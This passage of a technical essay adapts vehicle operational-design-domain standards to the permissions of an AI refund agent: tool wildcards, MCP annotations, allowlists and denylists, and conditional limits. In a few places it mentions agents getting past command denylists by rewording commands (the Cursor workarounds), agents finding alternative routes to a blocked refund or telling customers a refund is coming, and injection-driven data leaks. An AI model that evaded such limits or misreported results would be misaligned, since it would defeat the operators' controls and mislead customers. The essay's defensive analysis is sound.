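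Ryan and McDermid give the example of an image recogniser that labelled street art on a building as a bus. A vehicle could encounter that wall on a dry day, on an approved type of road, with every attribute of its ODD satisfied. Conversely, fog or rain that makes driving harder for a human won't necessarily degrade the model's performance. Ryan and McDermid argue that a tighter description and more training data close only a few of the gaps, and that a detailed ODD may produce false confidence.

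Engineers would begin with the human description of the domain, train the model, and then probe it to find where it fails. They would use the results to refine the domain, protect against the gaps elsewhere in the system, and retrain only where a gap is dangerous and they can't manage it better by other means. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and each round of training could move the gaps.

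The diagnosis is more convincing than the proposed remedy. A buyer can't do much with a domain written as a set of number arrays, and a retailer that rents its model from another company may have no access to the model's internals. The retailer can still run several thousand old tickets through the agent and sort the failures, which would show whether "English, one order, paid by card" is a real boundary of what the agent can handle or only a convenient description.

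### What predicts failure

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) comes closest to testing the objection directly. Five language models played a game on a grid in which the player collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. The player sees only the squares nearby, some squares are hidden or misreported, hazards spread, and the game sometimes moves the player elsewhere without warning. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then tried to predict the wins and losses of four of the models from nine features of the game, such as the amount of noise and the distance to the door. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight.

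The predictions were right about 60 percent of the time. With all the disturbances switched on, those four models lost more than 60 percent of their games, so always predicting a loss would have been about as accurate for those games. The regression also covered games with a single disturbance, where the balance of wins and losses may have differed. The designers knew every setting of the game, but their categories were still little help in predicting who would win.

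Some disturbances helped. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, apparently because it saw more of the grid. Two models did better with moderate noise, and another did better with more hidden squares. This partly supports Ryan and McDermid. These trials had only five games per setting, and this kind of regression misses effects that rise and then fall, so the nine features may determine more than the 60 percent figure suggests.

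The causes of failure also differ between models in the same surroundings. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) used a language model to assign causes to 1,995 failed runs. It attributed 32.5 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures to the environment. For GPT-4o-mini, planning errors and memory limits made up 83 percent, which leaves at most 17 percent for the environment. Both models are old, but a retailer that changes its model may still find that an ODD written around the previous model's weaknesses does not suit the new one.

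Evidence is mixed on whether services or people cause agents more trouble. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found agents much more sensitive to faulty tools than to badly worded requests. A model can often work out what an unclear message means, but it can't reconstruct data it never received. Among user-side problems, contradictory instructions did the most damage. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which covers 21 models, agents mostly coped with disturbances to their observations but still had difficulty with failures during the execution of a call. Larger models weren't consistently better. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes agents that planned a task correctly but failed because a website had shut down.

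*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on tasks similar to the retailer's, including support tickets and returns. Rewording the requests and adding distractions and corrections lowered the success rate from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. Rate limits did the most harm of any single type of fault, though they reduced success by only 2.5 percent compared with a mixture of faults. Faults and rewording each lowered success by 7.5 points for the simpler of the two agent designs and by 10 points for the other, which doesn't support Gupta's claim that faults do more harm. The study used only 20 tasks and models from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't establish which does more harm.

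The task itself may be the strongest predictor of whether an agent succeeds. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor for programming tasks that uses only properties known before the agent starts. It scores 0.841 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that it ranks every success above every failure. Such a predictor is well suited to an ODD, which has to specify which tasks the agent should take on. It would be a poor monitor, because it may be unable to distinguish a good run from a bad run of the same task. PAS 1883 needs no class for the task because a vehicle does much the same task all day. The refund agent's ODD would need one that covers the number of orders in a message, the kind of complaint, and the number of steps a solution takes.

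### Starting from what the agent can change

A better first division would separate what the agent can change from what it cannot. Builders of agent environments already use a similar division. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) treats every tool call as a read from or a write to an underlying database. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents know when not to act, sorts the tools in its 42 environments into lookup, verify (a check that alters nothing) and commit. For the refund agent, reading a ticket is a lookup, checking that an order qualifies is a verification, and paying or sending an e-mail is a commitment.

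This division doesn't depend on the agent's speed, and it handles most of the cases that were hard to classify under the old one. The receipt belongs with the things the agent can't change, whether it is an object or an actor. Sorting rules that the agent can edit belong with the things it can change, along with anything else it might rebuild.

Classifying an agent's surroundings only by what it can change makes reading look safer than it is, because a lookup can bring in hostile text and use up the rate limit. For everything the agent can't change, the developer should therefore also ask who can. For example, strangers write receipts, couriers update deliveries, and nobody in particular controls latency. This question makes two of the vehicle classes usable for software agents. Dynamic elements are the people and agents that act for their own reasons, and environmental conditions are the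 pressures that nobody directs at the agent. Scenery is reduced to an inventory of services with version numbers.

The benchmarks use the division between reading and writing to build environments and score runs, but this doesn't show that the division predicts failures better than the old classes. The division also ties the ODD to permissions, since what an agent can change depends on its tools. That may be an advantage. If the retailer gave the refund agent a tool for issuing vouchers, its ODD would immediately be out of date, and the developers would have to test the agent on vouchers before adding them to the ODD.

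## Hierarchy: naming a branch and including its leaves

PAS 1883 lets each writer decide how far down the attribute tree a definition goes. One definition may stop at "junctions" while another lists every kind of roundabout. But under the abstraction rule in clause 4 of Khastgir's text, anyone who defines an ODD at a higher level "shall comply with all the sub-attributes", even those the definition doesn't mention. If $L(a)$ is the set of leaves below an attribute $a$, a developer who includes $a$ is responsible for every member of $L(a)$.

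A developer who includes "junctions" includes all 15 types under it, because each kind of roundabout counts twice, with and without signals. When a leaf is a quantity, including it without a number covers the whole scale, so including "wind" without a limit includes hurricane-force winds.

An example in the annex of PAS 1883 shows how easily a writer can claim too much. It describes an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, first as a checklist and then in sentences. The vehicle could manage cracks and swells but not potholes or ruts, so the description had to list the leaves instead of including the whole "surface features" branch. The checklist also includes snow and standing water, in "small depths only". The sentences include both without limiting the depth, so someone who read only the sentences would expect the vehicle to drive through deep snow.

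Clause 7.1 of ISO 34503 repeats the rule but refers to "predefined" sub-attributes. This probably means those already in the tree, which would exclude any added later. PAS 1883 has no such qualifier, although the same clause requires definitions to be open to new attributes. Whatever level of the hierarchy they choose, writers must still specify the attributes that inform the safety case (in PAS 1883) or the scenario-based tests (in ISO 34503).

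### Excluding fifteen junctions in one line

ASAM's *OpenODD*, the concept paper that preceded version 1.0 of the language, applies inheritance to exclusions too. One example imports the PAS 1883 tree, marks motorways as suitable and marks "junction" as unsuitable. Every type of junction inherits the exclusion, so one line removes all 15. This may exclude more than the writer intended, because PAS 1883 counts grade-separated intersections, where one road passes over another, as junctions. A car with this ODD could drive along a motorway but not through an interchange.

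Another example allows all dynamic elements except when it rains. PAS 1883 counts the car's own speed as a dynamic element, so on a dry day the car may apparently go at any speed. In one of the paper's two draft notations, the rain condition has the path `dynamic_elements.weather.rain`, but PAS 1883 puts weather under environmental conditions, so a program that looked for rain at that path would not find it. This is presumably a slip, but it shows that naming elements by their position in a tree only works if writers remember the position.

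Inheritance also needs a way to make exceptions. ASAM quotes the designers of MUSICC, a catalogue of driving scenarios, who give the example "Rural roads except motorways". They argue that without such expressions, all but the simplest definitions would have to list every leaf.

### A city and a developer on the same tree

The rule lets people write at the level of detail they know. A city council knows that its streets have cyclists, fog and heavy traffic, but it has no reason to care about the radius of a curve. A developer has test results for particular leaves. Because a broad term stands for a definite set of leaves, a program can expand the council's and the developer's documents into leaves and check whether the city's set lies inside the vehicle's.

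ASAM compares the conditions expected in a city with those a vehicle can handle. The city's conditions include all traffic except lorries, at any density, in sun, rain, fog or snow. The vehicle can handle light and medium traffic without cyclists, in sun or rain. The city's description doesn't list cyclists, but "traffic" includes them, so they appear as a gap, along with dense traffic, fog and snow. Traffic in the city is also expected to travel at up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle's own limit is 50 km/h. ASAM points out that this difference is not a gap in itself, because the vehicle has to cope with faster traffic, not match its speed. A program that compared the two numbers under the single label "speed" would wrongly report a gap.

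The comparison works only if the council and the developer use the same tree. If the council adds e-scooters under traffic and the developer's copy lacks that entry, the program can't determine whether the vehicle handles them.

### Wildcards for the refund agent

Software already has many such trees. A file path runs from a folder down to a file. A domain name starts with the most specific part, so `pay.shop.example` lies under `shop.example`. Cloud providers name databases and storage in similar strings. Administrators cover whole branches with a wildcard, usually an asterisk, although how much it covers varies. It stands for one level of the name in a website's security certificate but can stand for several in AWS permission policies.

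Tools often have names of this kind too. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), allows dots in tool names and gives `admin.tools.list` as a valid example. It assigns no meaning to the dots, so a rule for `admin.*` matches only the text of a tool's name.

The table shows three possible rules for the refund agent, assuming that its payment provider offers four tools and that the gateway blocks anything that no rule allows.

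| Tool | What it does | `payments.*` | `payments.refund.*` | `payments.refund.create` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `payments.refund.create` | Pays a customer back | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `payments.refund.lookup` | Shows earlier refunds | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| `payments.payout.create` | Sends money to any bank account | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `payments.card.delete` | Deletes a saved card | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

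The broadest rule is too broad because the 200-pound limit applies only to refunds, so it wouldn't stop a payout of 5,000 pounds. Under the narrowest rule, the agent can't look up earlier refunds, so it may pay the same customer twice.

Under the abstraction rule, a vehicle developer who includes a whole branch needs evidence for every leaf, which discourages broad claims. A software wildcard such as `payments.*` also includes a whole branch, but it encourages broad claims because the administrator who writes it avoids listing the tools and promises nothing about how well the agent uses them. An operating envelope could borrow the vehicle rule by requiring whoever includes a branch to show test results for each tool beneath it.

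### New leaves, second routes and general tools

Suppose the payment provider adds a new leaf, `payments.refund.bulk`, which pays a list of customers in one call. Both wildcard rules in the table allow it immediately, though nobody at the retailer has decided that the agent should have it. The 200-pound check was written for a tool with one amount, so it may not apply. Under MCP, a server's tool list may change over time, and the server should notify clients that have asked for updates. The notification doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again to see them.

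Vehicle trees grow too, but a new entry there usually names something that was already on the road, while a new tool gives the agent a new ability. The danger comes only from included branches, because a new leaf below an excluded branch is excluded automatically, which at worst stops the agent from doing something useful. This is a good reason to exclude at the top of the tree and include near the bottom.

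PAS 1883 lists roundabouts and intersections as separate kinds of junction, but a note calls roundabouts "a special type of intersection". Excluding intersections therefore excludes roundabouts according to the note but not according to the hierarchy. In software, this kind of ambiguity leaves a second route to something that was meant to be blocked. A link in a permitted folder can lead to a file in a forbidden one, and two domain names can lead to the same server. A retailer might block `payments.refund.create` after hours but forget that marking an order as returned triggers an automatic refund.

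MCP tools can also return links to files and other resources that may not be in the server's resource list. An administrator who writes rules from that list would miss the unlisted ones. Checking permission at the object itself is safer. Model Context Protocol advises servers that authenticate callers to verify, on every call, that the caller may use the object an identifier refers to, such as a numbered shopping basket. With this check, the number of routes to the basket matters much less.

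A general tool such as a shell or a browser is a single leaf, but it can reach most of the tree. If the refund agent had a shell with the payment provider's password, the distinctions in the table would no longer limit what it could do. The MCP specification's example of a database tool, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a query. The server can have the region copied into a header, where network equipment can check it without reading the rest of the request. But the query determines whether the call reads one order or deletes them all.

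The nearest road equivalent to a shell is the geo-fenced area, which is a single leaf under zones but may contain tunnels, junctions and schools. An inspector can drive around the area and list what is in it, but nobody can list everything a shell can do, because it runs whatever program the model writes.

### Versions, effects and several parents

Fixing the version of the tree prevents a rule from automatically extending to new leaves. ASAM's list of user needs includes a version-controlled format and a way to find which test scenarios a change of ODD adds or removes. The retailer could expand `payments.refund.*` on the day it approves the rule, store the resulting tool names and input formats, and block anything new until a person has reviewed it. MCP gives limited help with this. Its tool definitions have no version field, and the lifetime a server attaches to its tool list (five minutes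 in the specification's example) only sets how long clients may reuse their copy. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) adopted a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, but that policy covers the protocol, not a provider's tools. A stored list also can't reveal a change in a tool's behaviour if its name and input format stay the same.

Another remedy is to classify tools by their effect, such as read, write or irreversible, rather than by their place in the hierarchy. A rule that allows only reading would then admit a new lookup tool but exclude the bulk refund. Two routes to the same refund would both count as writes. A shell would belong in the most dangerous class, since it can do anything the other tools can. These classes are broad, however. A five-pound refund and the deletion of a customer's account are both writes, so the retailer would still need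 to specify names and amounts.

The tree could also give each item several parents, as an ontology does. The `ADDCOND` command in ASAM's draft notation attaches a new item to a concept as its child, unless the writer states another relationship. The refund tool could then be listed under payments, under writes and under "sends money out". If the retailer excluded everything that sends money out, that would also exclude the automatic refund in the order system, as long as somebody had listed it in that category. The rules would have to cover items with one allowed parent and one excluded parent. Excluding those items is safest, though the agent may then lose tools for reasons that are hard to trace.

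None of this makes a shell safe to include. The retailer can replace it with narrow tools, or limit what it can reach by running it on an isolated machine with no payment password and no internet access. In the second case, the tool's name hardly matters because the limit applies to the machine.

### MCP's labels, and whose word they rest on

MCP already has a basic classification by effect. A tool definition may carry four annotations, explained in a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The last column applies them to the refund tool.

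| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if absent | `payments.refund.create` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, does it destroy rather than add? | Yes | Arguably no |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Only if the provider ignores duplicates |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | Yes |

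None of the four annotations covers whether an action can be undone, which is what the retailer most needs to know. Under `destructiveHint`, a provider could reasonably mark both the refund and e-mail tools as non-destructive, because a refund only adds a record and an e-mail only adds a message. But the retailer can't count on getting the money back or unsending the e-mail.

The default values for missing annotations are deliberately cautious, but software doesn't always follow them. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a program that sorts tools into read, write and destructive classes, so that an administrator can permit an agent to use one class without the others. The program puts tools with no annotations in the write class, and *Deep Dive* describes this as following the specification's pessimistic defaults. But those defaults treat such tools as potentially destructive. Because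 the program classes them as write tools, an agent with permission to write but not to destroy could call a deletion tool that nobody had labelled.

A more basic problem is that the label comes from whoever runs the server. A dishonest operator can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The specification therefore says that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Model Context Protocol's developer documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what use a client could make of information it can't trust. The reviewers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to Model Context Protocol's post, most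 clients in practice trust a server once it is installed.

An accurate label still describes only one tool. The same post cites the programmer Simon Willison, who warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The refund agent has all three, since it reads orders, reads tickets from strangers and sends e-mail. Even if every tool is labelled accurately, the agent could still e-mail one customer's address to another. The post recommends using annotations as one input to policy and relying on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network limits, for guarantees.

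In the vehicle standards, the developer classifies the road. The retailer can likewise classify its tools by reading the provider's documentation, trying each tool on a test account and assigning its own labels. It could then allow `orders.*` for tools it has labelled read-only, and list `payments.refund.create` and the e-mail tool by their full names. It should also tie each rule to a specific server, because MCP does not require tool names or server names to be unique across servers, so an unrelated server could also offer a tool called `orders.export`.

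## Inclusion, exclusion and the meaning of silence

Almost no definition mentions every entry in its attribute tree, so readers need to know how to treat the rest. Unmentioned entries are outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode.

ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD applies "permissive" and "restrictive" to both whole definitions and single statements. For a whole definition, the mode determines whether anything left unmentioned is included or excluded. For a single statement, the words describe only whether it allows or excludes the thing it names, so `SUITABLE Motorway` is permissive and `UNSUITABLE T-junction` is restrictive. A definition may mix both kinds of statement but has only one mode, and ASAM recommends the restrictive one.

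A definition that lists no conditions allows nothing in restrictive mode and everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode. A developer could submit such a definition, because only the mode and a reference to a taxonomy are compulsory. ASAM advises writers to state numerical limits in either mode. Without them, a permissive definition covers every lane width in the taxonomy, including widths such as 1.5 metres that an ordinary car is unlikely to manage.

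Lawyers use "permissive" and "restrictive" in the opposite way from ODD standards. In ASAM's example, a lawyer would call "The court allows act x" permissive because it grants a permission. In an ODD, the same sentence is restrictive because listing what is allowed implies that everything else is not. A city's lawyers who ask for a "permissive" definition may therefore get the opposite of what they meant. Writing "anything not listed is outside" is safer.

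### Conditions that nobody foresaw

ASAM takes its main argument for the restrictive default from MUSICC. Connected Places Catapult's *Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes MUSICC as a shared library of test scenarios for regulators, which the Catapult and Britain's Department for Transport developed in 2019 and 2020. MUSICC's users described an ODD by writing a search query. The designers concluded that this was too simple for many uses and set out what a proper language for describing ODDs would need.

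The MUSICC designers' argument concerns conditions missing from the taxonomy. Suppose a delivery drone lands in front of a car whose developers used a taxonomy with no entry for drones. Under a restrictive definition, the drone is clearly outside the domain. This agrees with SAE's definition of an ODD, because developers can hardly have designed a car specifically for something they didn't foresee. Under a permissive definition, the MUSICC designers found it unclear whether the developers had claimed drones as part of the domain.

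ASAM removes the ambiguity, but adding an element to its taxonomy can widen existing permissive definitions, though not restrictive ones. An element missing from the tree is outside a permissive definition until somebody adds it, and from then on it is inside. If a committee adds drones, every permissive definition that refers to the latest version will include them, though no developer has tested a car with one.

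A permissive writer also can't exclude a condition that isn't in the tree. In ASAM's example, the tree divides rainfall into low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. A permissive writer who wants to exclude cloudbursts must first add "cloud burst" to the tree, whereas a restrictive writer who lists only low and medium has already excluded them.

ASAM asks only that a definition be complete relative to its tree, with every attribute either in or out. Setting a mode does this in one line, which is convenient but also decides the status of attributes the writer may never have looked at.

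### A motorway without its slip road

PAS 1883 names neither an inclusive nor an exclusive mode, though it should have. In the first worked example in its annex, the checklist has a yes or no for four types of road, but the standard's taxonomy has seven. Without a stated mode, a reader can't tell whether the missing types are included or excluded.

| Road type | Khastgir's checklist | Read restrictively | Read permissively |
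|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| A-roads | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| B-roads | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| Minor roads | No | Outside | Outside |
| Slip roads | Not mentioned | Outside | Inside |
| Parking | Not mentioned | Outside | Inside |
| Shared space | Not mentioned | Outside | Inside |

Under a restrictive reading, the car may use a motorway but not the slip road that leads to it. That would be tolerable for a Level 3 car whose driver joins the motorway by hand and then switches the system on, but it would make a driverless lorry useless. Under a permissive reading, the car may also drive in shared space, among pedestrians, although its developer has ruled out quiet residential streets. Neither result looks intended. The example most likely omits slip roads by mistake, since the annex's other checklist, for the trial in the Olympic Park, has an answer for all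 seven types.

The same checklist has no rows for junctions, weather, light or traffic. The prose version adds only that the car may not use motorways in rain. Under a strict restrictive reading, the car may never drive, because neither day nor night is inside the domain. A permissive reading would mean the developer has claimed that the car can drive in hurricanes and volcanic ash. A sensible reader will guess that the example covers only the drivable area and apply restrictive mode within it, but nothing in the example confirms this. A definition therefore needs to name the branches it covers as well as its mode.

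The checklist and the sentences also differ in what they leave out. The checklist rejects right-hand traffic, whereas the sentences only allow left-hand traffic. These are equivalent in restrictive mode, but in permissive mode the sentences alone would also let the car drive in countries with right-hand traffic, such as France. The sentences for the Olympic Park vehicle allow shared space and mention no other type of road, so in permissive mode they would also allow it on a motorway.

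These sentences make sense only in restrictive mode, yet some of them forbid things that the mode would exclude anyway, such as minor roads. The redundancy is useful because a test engineer who reads "we do not allow minor roads" learns that somebody considered them, even though a program treats the statement the same as silence.

ASAM's own example of a restrictive definition contains a worse error, though one that the first test drive would reveal. Its two draft notations are supposed to express the same domain for a T-junction, but one requires left-hand traffic and the other marks it as unsuitable. The second never mentions right-hand traffic, so restrictive mode excludes that too, and the car is not allowed to drive on either side of the road.

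### Defaults within defaults

In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) adapt ASAM's modes to farm machines and let the writer set a mode for each attribute. If "tractor" is restrictive, the writer has to list every kind of tractor the machine may meet, and an empty list excludes all tractors. Felske and colleagues warn that writing such lists can take an impractical amount of work. Their compromise treats the whole definition as restrictive but each attribute it mentions as permissive. Mentioning "tractor" then includes all tractors, and the writer can narrow that to green tractors, or to green tractors under 200 kW.

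The compromise saves a lot of typing, but its results depend on what counts as a mention. In the PAS 1883 checklist, "drivable area type" is the heading above the four road types. If the heading counts, the rule includes every sub-attribute that the checklist leaves out, so slip roads, parking and shared space are inside the operational design domain. If only the rows with answers count, all three are outside it.

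*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) sets permissive definitions aside and writes ISO's tree as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The paper calls the result restrictive because writers must specify its parameters. But the template supplies default values, and writers need to fill in only the entries that have none. Direction of travel has no default, so the writer must choose left or right. Lane usage defaults to "true", so a writer who skips it still includes it.

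Leaving a compulsory entry blank counts as an error, not as a yes or a no. This rule would have caught the missing slip road. Answering a hundred such questions would be tedious, but a template could reasonably require answers for the few attributes where a wrong guess is dangerous.

### Whose document it is

Which reading of silence is cautious also depends on who wrote the document. When ASAM compares a city's description with a vehicle's, the city's entry for road users is "not lorries", which means that any other road user may turn up. This is the right way to read a council's description, because a council that doesn't mention horses hasn't ruled them out.

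The vehicle's entry has the same form, "not cyclists", but there it is risky because it includes horses, trams and everything else in the tree. The city's weather entry has the opposite fault. It lists sun, fog, rain and snow, so anyone who reads it restrictively will expect the city to have no hail.

To test whether the ODD covers the TOD, a cautious checker reads the ODD as narrowly as its text permits and the TOD as broadly as its text permits. The restrictive default therefore suits a statement of what a system can handle, and the permissive default suits a description of what it may encounter. For example, if the developers of the retailer's refund agent list the kinds of ticket that arrived last month, they should assume that other kinds will come. If they list the kinds the agent passed its tests on, they should not assume that it can handle any others.

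### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security settled on the restrictive default decades before anyone wrote an ODD. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder include "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They credit the idea to Edward Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

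Part of their reasoning, like the MUSICC argument, is that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, and refusal is the safer default for those. They also reason that a legitimate user who lacks a permission someone forgot to grant will get an error message and complain, whereas a forgotten prohibition causes no errors and may go unnoticed until the wrong person takes advantage of it.

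An allowlist specifies what is allowed, and a denylist specifies what is forbidden. AWS's gateway for agents uses an allowlist. If a retailer forgets to include the order lookup, the agent fails on its first ticket and an engineer fixes the policy within the hour. If the retailer used a denylist and forgot to include the payout tool, the mistake could go unnoticed for a year.

The argument assumes that somebody notices a refusal, which is less certain with an agent than with a person. An agent whose refund call fails may look for another way to satisfy the customer, such as marking the order as returned, or may tell the customer that the refund is on its way. The retailer would have to log refusals and review them.

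An allowlist of tools also doesn't restrict which tickets the refund agent accepts, because the gateway checks only tool calls. Unless something sorts the tickets first, the agent's operating envelope is restrictive for actions but permissive for tickets.

### Allow, ask and deny

Coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's machine, have the most developed rules of this kind. In early 2026, Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code described three lists of rules. An allow rule lets a tool call proceed, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule pauses the program until the user approves. Each rule names a tool and may add a pattern, such as one that matches commands beginning with certain words.

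If no rule matches, reading files in the project needs no approval, but editing files and running most shell commands do. The user can change this for all unlisted calls, with one setting that refuses whatever would otherwise need approval and another that skips the prompts. In ASAM's terms, the first is a global restrictive mode and the second a global permissive one. The default between them is "ask", which the vehicle standards lack. ASAM requires every situation to be either inside or outside the domain.

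When rules conflict, the outcome depends on their order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. According to OpenAI's documentation, its agent Codex likewise applies the strictest matching rule to shell commands. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has the same three outcomes, but the last matching rule decides. It also allows most actions that no rule covers. The table applies both orders to the retailer's payment tools.

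| Rules, in the order written | Call | Strictest rule wins | Last match wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny `payments.*`, allow `payments.refund.create` | Refund | Blocked | Allowed |
| Allow `payments.refund.create`, deny `payments.*` | Refund | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allow `payments.*`, deny `payments.payout.create` | Payout | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deny `payments.payout.create`, allow `payments.*` | Payout | Blocked | Allowed |

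If the strictest rule wins, the order of the lines makes no difference, and nobody can undo a prohibition by adding a line below it. The drawback is that "no payments except refunds", in the first row, can't be written as a denial with an exception. The retailer has to leave the other payment tools unlisted and rely on a restrictive default. If the last match wins, the exception is easy to write, but the order matters. The bottom row reverses the two rules that protect the retailer in the row above, and this allows a payout to any bank account.

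ASAM's concept paper sets no such order. It makes the writer responsible for ensuring that mixing permissive and restrictive statements doesn't accidentally change the scope. That may be enough for a document that engineers discuss before they sign it. But an enforcement point needs an answer in milliseconds, so its builder must choose an order. For an agent that can move money, it should be the strictest-rule order.

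### Commands that mean the same thing

Denylists work especially badly for shells, because a shell offers many ways to express the same action and a rule that matches text checks only the wording. An agent can get past a denylist without bad intentions. If its usual command for deleting a folder is blocked, it may try another, as a programmer would.

In July 2025 the security firm Backslash reported four kinds of workaround for the command denylist in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's makers then withdrew the denylist and told users to rely on an allowlist. Other workarounds were bound to exist, so blocking those four would not have solved the underlying problem.

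Allowlists of commands are also sensitive to wording, though this causes fewer problems than it does for denylists. Anthropic's documentation warns that patterns which try to limit a command's arguments are fragile, because small changes in wording defeat them. But if a harmless command in an unexpected form fails to match an allowlist, the user sees a prompt. The main danger is an entry that is too broad, such as one that allows a program capable of running others.

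### Prompts that people approve by habit

An allowlist interrupts work. Programmers run many commands, and every useful one that nobody listed produces a prompt or a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts and cites this as a reason to worry about approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many similar ones.

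A 93 percent approval rate alone doesn't show whether users can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The rate would be the same if users rejected exactly the harmful 7 percent or if they approved 93 percent of requests at random, in which case about 93 of every 100 harmful requests would go through. Telling these cases apart would require planting requests that a careful person should refuse and counting how many people refuse them.

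Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. So at least some of them have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the agent work and interrupting it. This is reasonable for file edits, which users can reverse, but interrupting the agent can't undo an e-mail it has already sent.

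A restrictive definition can thus be permissive in practice. The rules still require approval for everything unlisted, but the person who gives it now approves requests without considering them, or has turned off the prompts. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated something like this in another of their principles, psychological acceptability, which holds that protection has to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

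Reducing the number of permission prompts would help more than making them stricter. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, an isolated area in which the agent can access only certain folders and contact only approved internet addresses. The agent can run most commands inside the sandbox without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. The sandbox still relies on an allowlist, but the list covers folders and addresses, which are few enough to list and hard to reword.

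### Choosing a default

The restrictive default is right when the useful actions are few, a mistake is hard to reverse, and strangers can influence what the agent attempts. All three apply to refunds and e-mail. The retailer can list four or five tools in an afternoon, and leaving one out does little harm because the agent can hand the ticket to staff.

A permissive default is defensible when a mistake does little harm and something else contains it. A coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a project, on an isolated machine with no passwords, can reasonably run any command that nobody has forbidden, but only because the machine's outer limits are restrictive. For vehicles, ASAM suggests permissive mode for wide domains, where a list of exclusions is much shorter than a list of inclusions. That is reasonable if the definition fixes the version of the tree and the developer has reviewed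 every entry, because the permissive file is then just a shorter way to write a restrictive one.

"Ask" works only while questions are rare, so it is harder to justify as a general default than its popularity suggests. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 tickets a day and asks about every one that its tested list doesn't cover. If that is 2 percent of tickets, staff get 20 questions and can open each order. If it is 30 percent, they get 300 and will probably click through most of them without checking. If questions approach 300 a day, the retailer should either test the agent on the most common unlisted tickets and add them to the list, or route those tickets to staff from the start.

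## Limits that hold only in combination

A car that can handle motorways and rain separately may not be able to handle motorways in rain. In the annex of PAS 1883, Khastgir concedes that a checklist "might fall short in capturing the dependencies between ODD attributes". The example's prose version therefore ends with an exception that the checklist lacks: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." This is a conditional rule, which limits one attribute depending on the value of another. A note in the same standard gives another example, a driving system with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

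PAS 1883 permits such rules but doesn't require them. Khastgir advises developers to consider weather conditions together, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. Yet the example for the Olympic Park vehicle sets separate limits of 15 m/s for wind and 10 mm/h for rain. Together, these limits allow a near gale with heavy rain, by the standard's scales. The vehicle may well have coped with that, but the definition doesn't show whether the engineers tested it in wind and rain together or only separately.

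### What separate lists can express

Suppose a definition has $n$ attributes and lists the permitted values of each, with $A_i$ as the list for attribute $i$. If no rule connects the lists, the domain is their product,

$$D = A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n,$$

which contains every combination of one value from each list. With two numerical attributes, such as wind and rain, the product is a rectangle, including the corner where both are at their maximum. A real domain is usually a smaller subset of the product, often with that corner missing.

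Swapping the value of one attribute between two situations inside the domain tests whether lists are enough. If the domain is a product of lists, both resulting situations are also inside it. In Khastgir's example, the domain includes a motorway in dry weather and an A-road in rain, but swapping the weather produces a motorway in rain, which is outside, so no pair of lists can describe the domain. A developer who has only lists must either wrongly include motorways in rain or exclude all motorways or all driving in rain.

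Adding restrictions causes no such trouble, because the overlap of two products is always a product:

$$(A_1 \times A_2) \cap (B_1 \times B_2) = (A_1 \cap B_1) \times (A_2 \cap B_2).$$

The union of two products is itself a product only if one contains the other or they differ in a single attribute. Two domains that are identical except that one covers A-roads and the other B-roads can safely become one set of lists, but not if they also differ in weather.

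### Merging two domains

ASAM's concept paper illustrates this with two domains. One covers highways at up to 130 km/h in sun, and the other covers urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sun or rain. Merging them list by list gives highways and urban roads, speeds up to 130 km/h, and sun or rain. The table shows the top speed in each case, with a dash where a domain doesn't apply.

| Road and weather | Highway domain | Urban domain | Lists merged |
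|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, sun | 130 km/h | – | 130 km/h |
| Highway, rain | – | – | 130 km/h |
| Urban road, sun | – | 50 km/h | 130 km/h |
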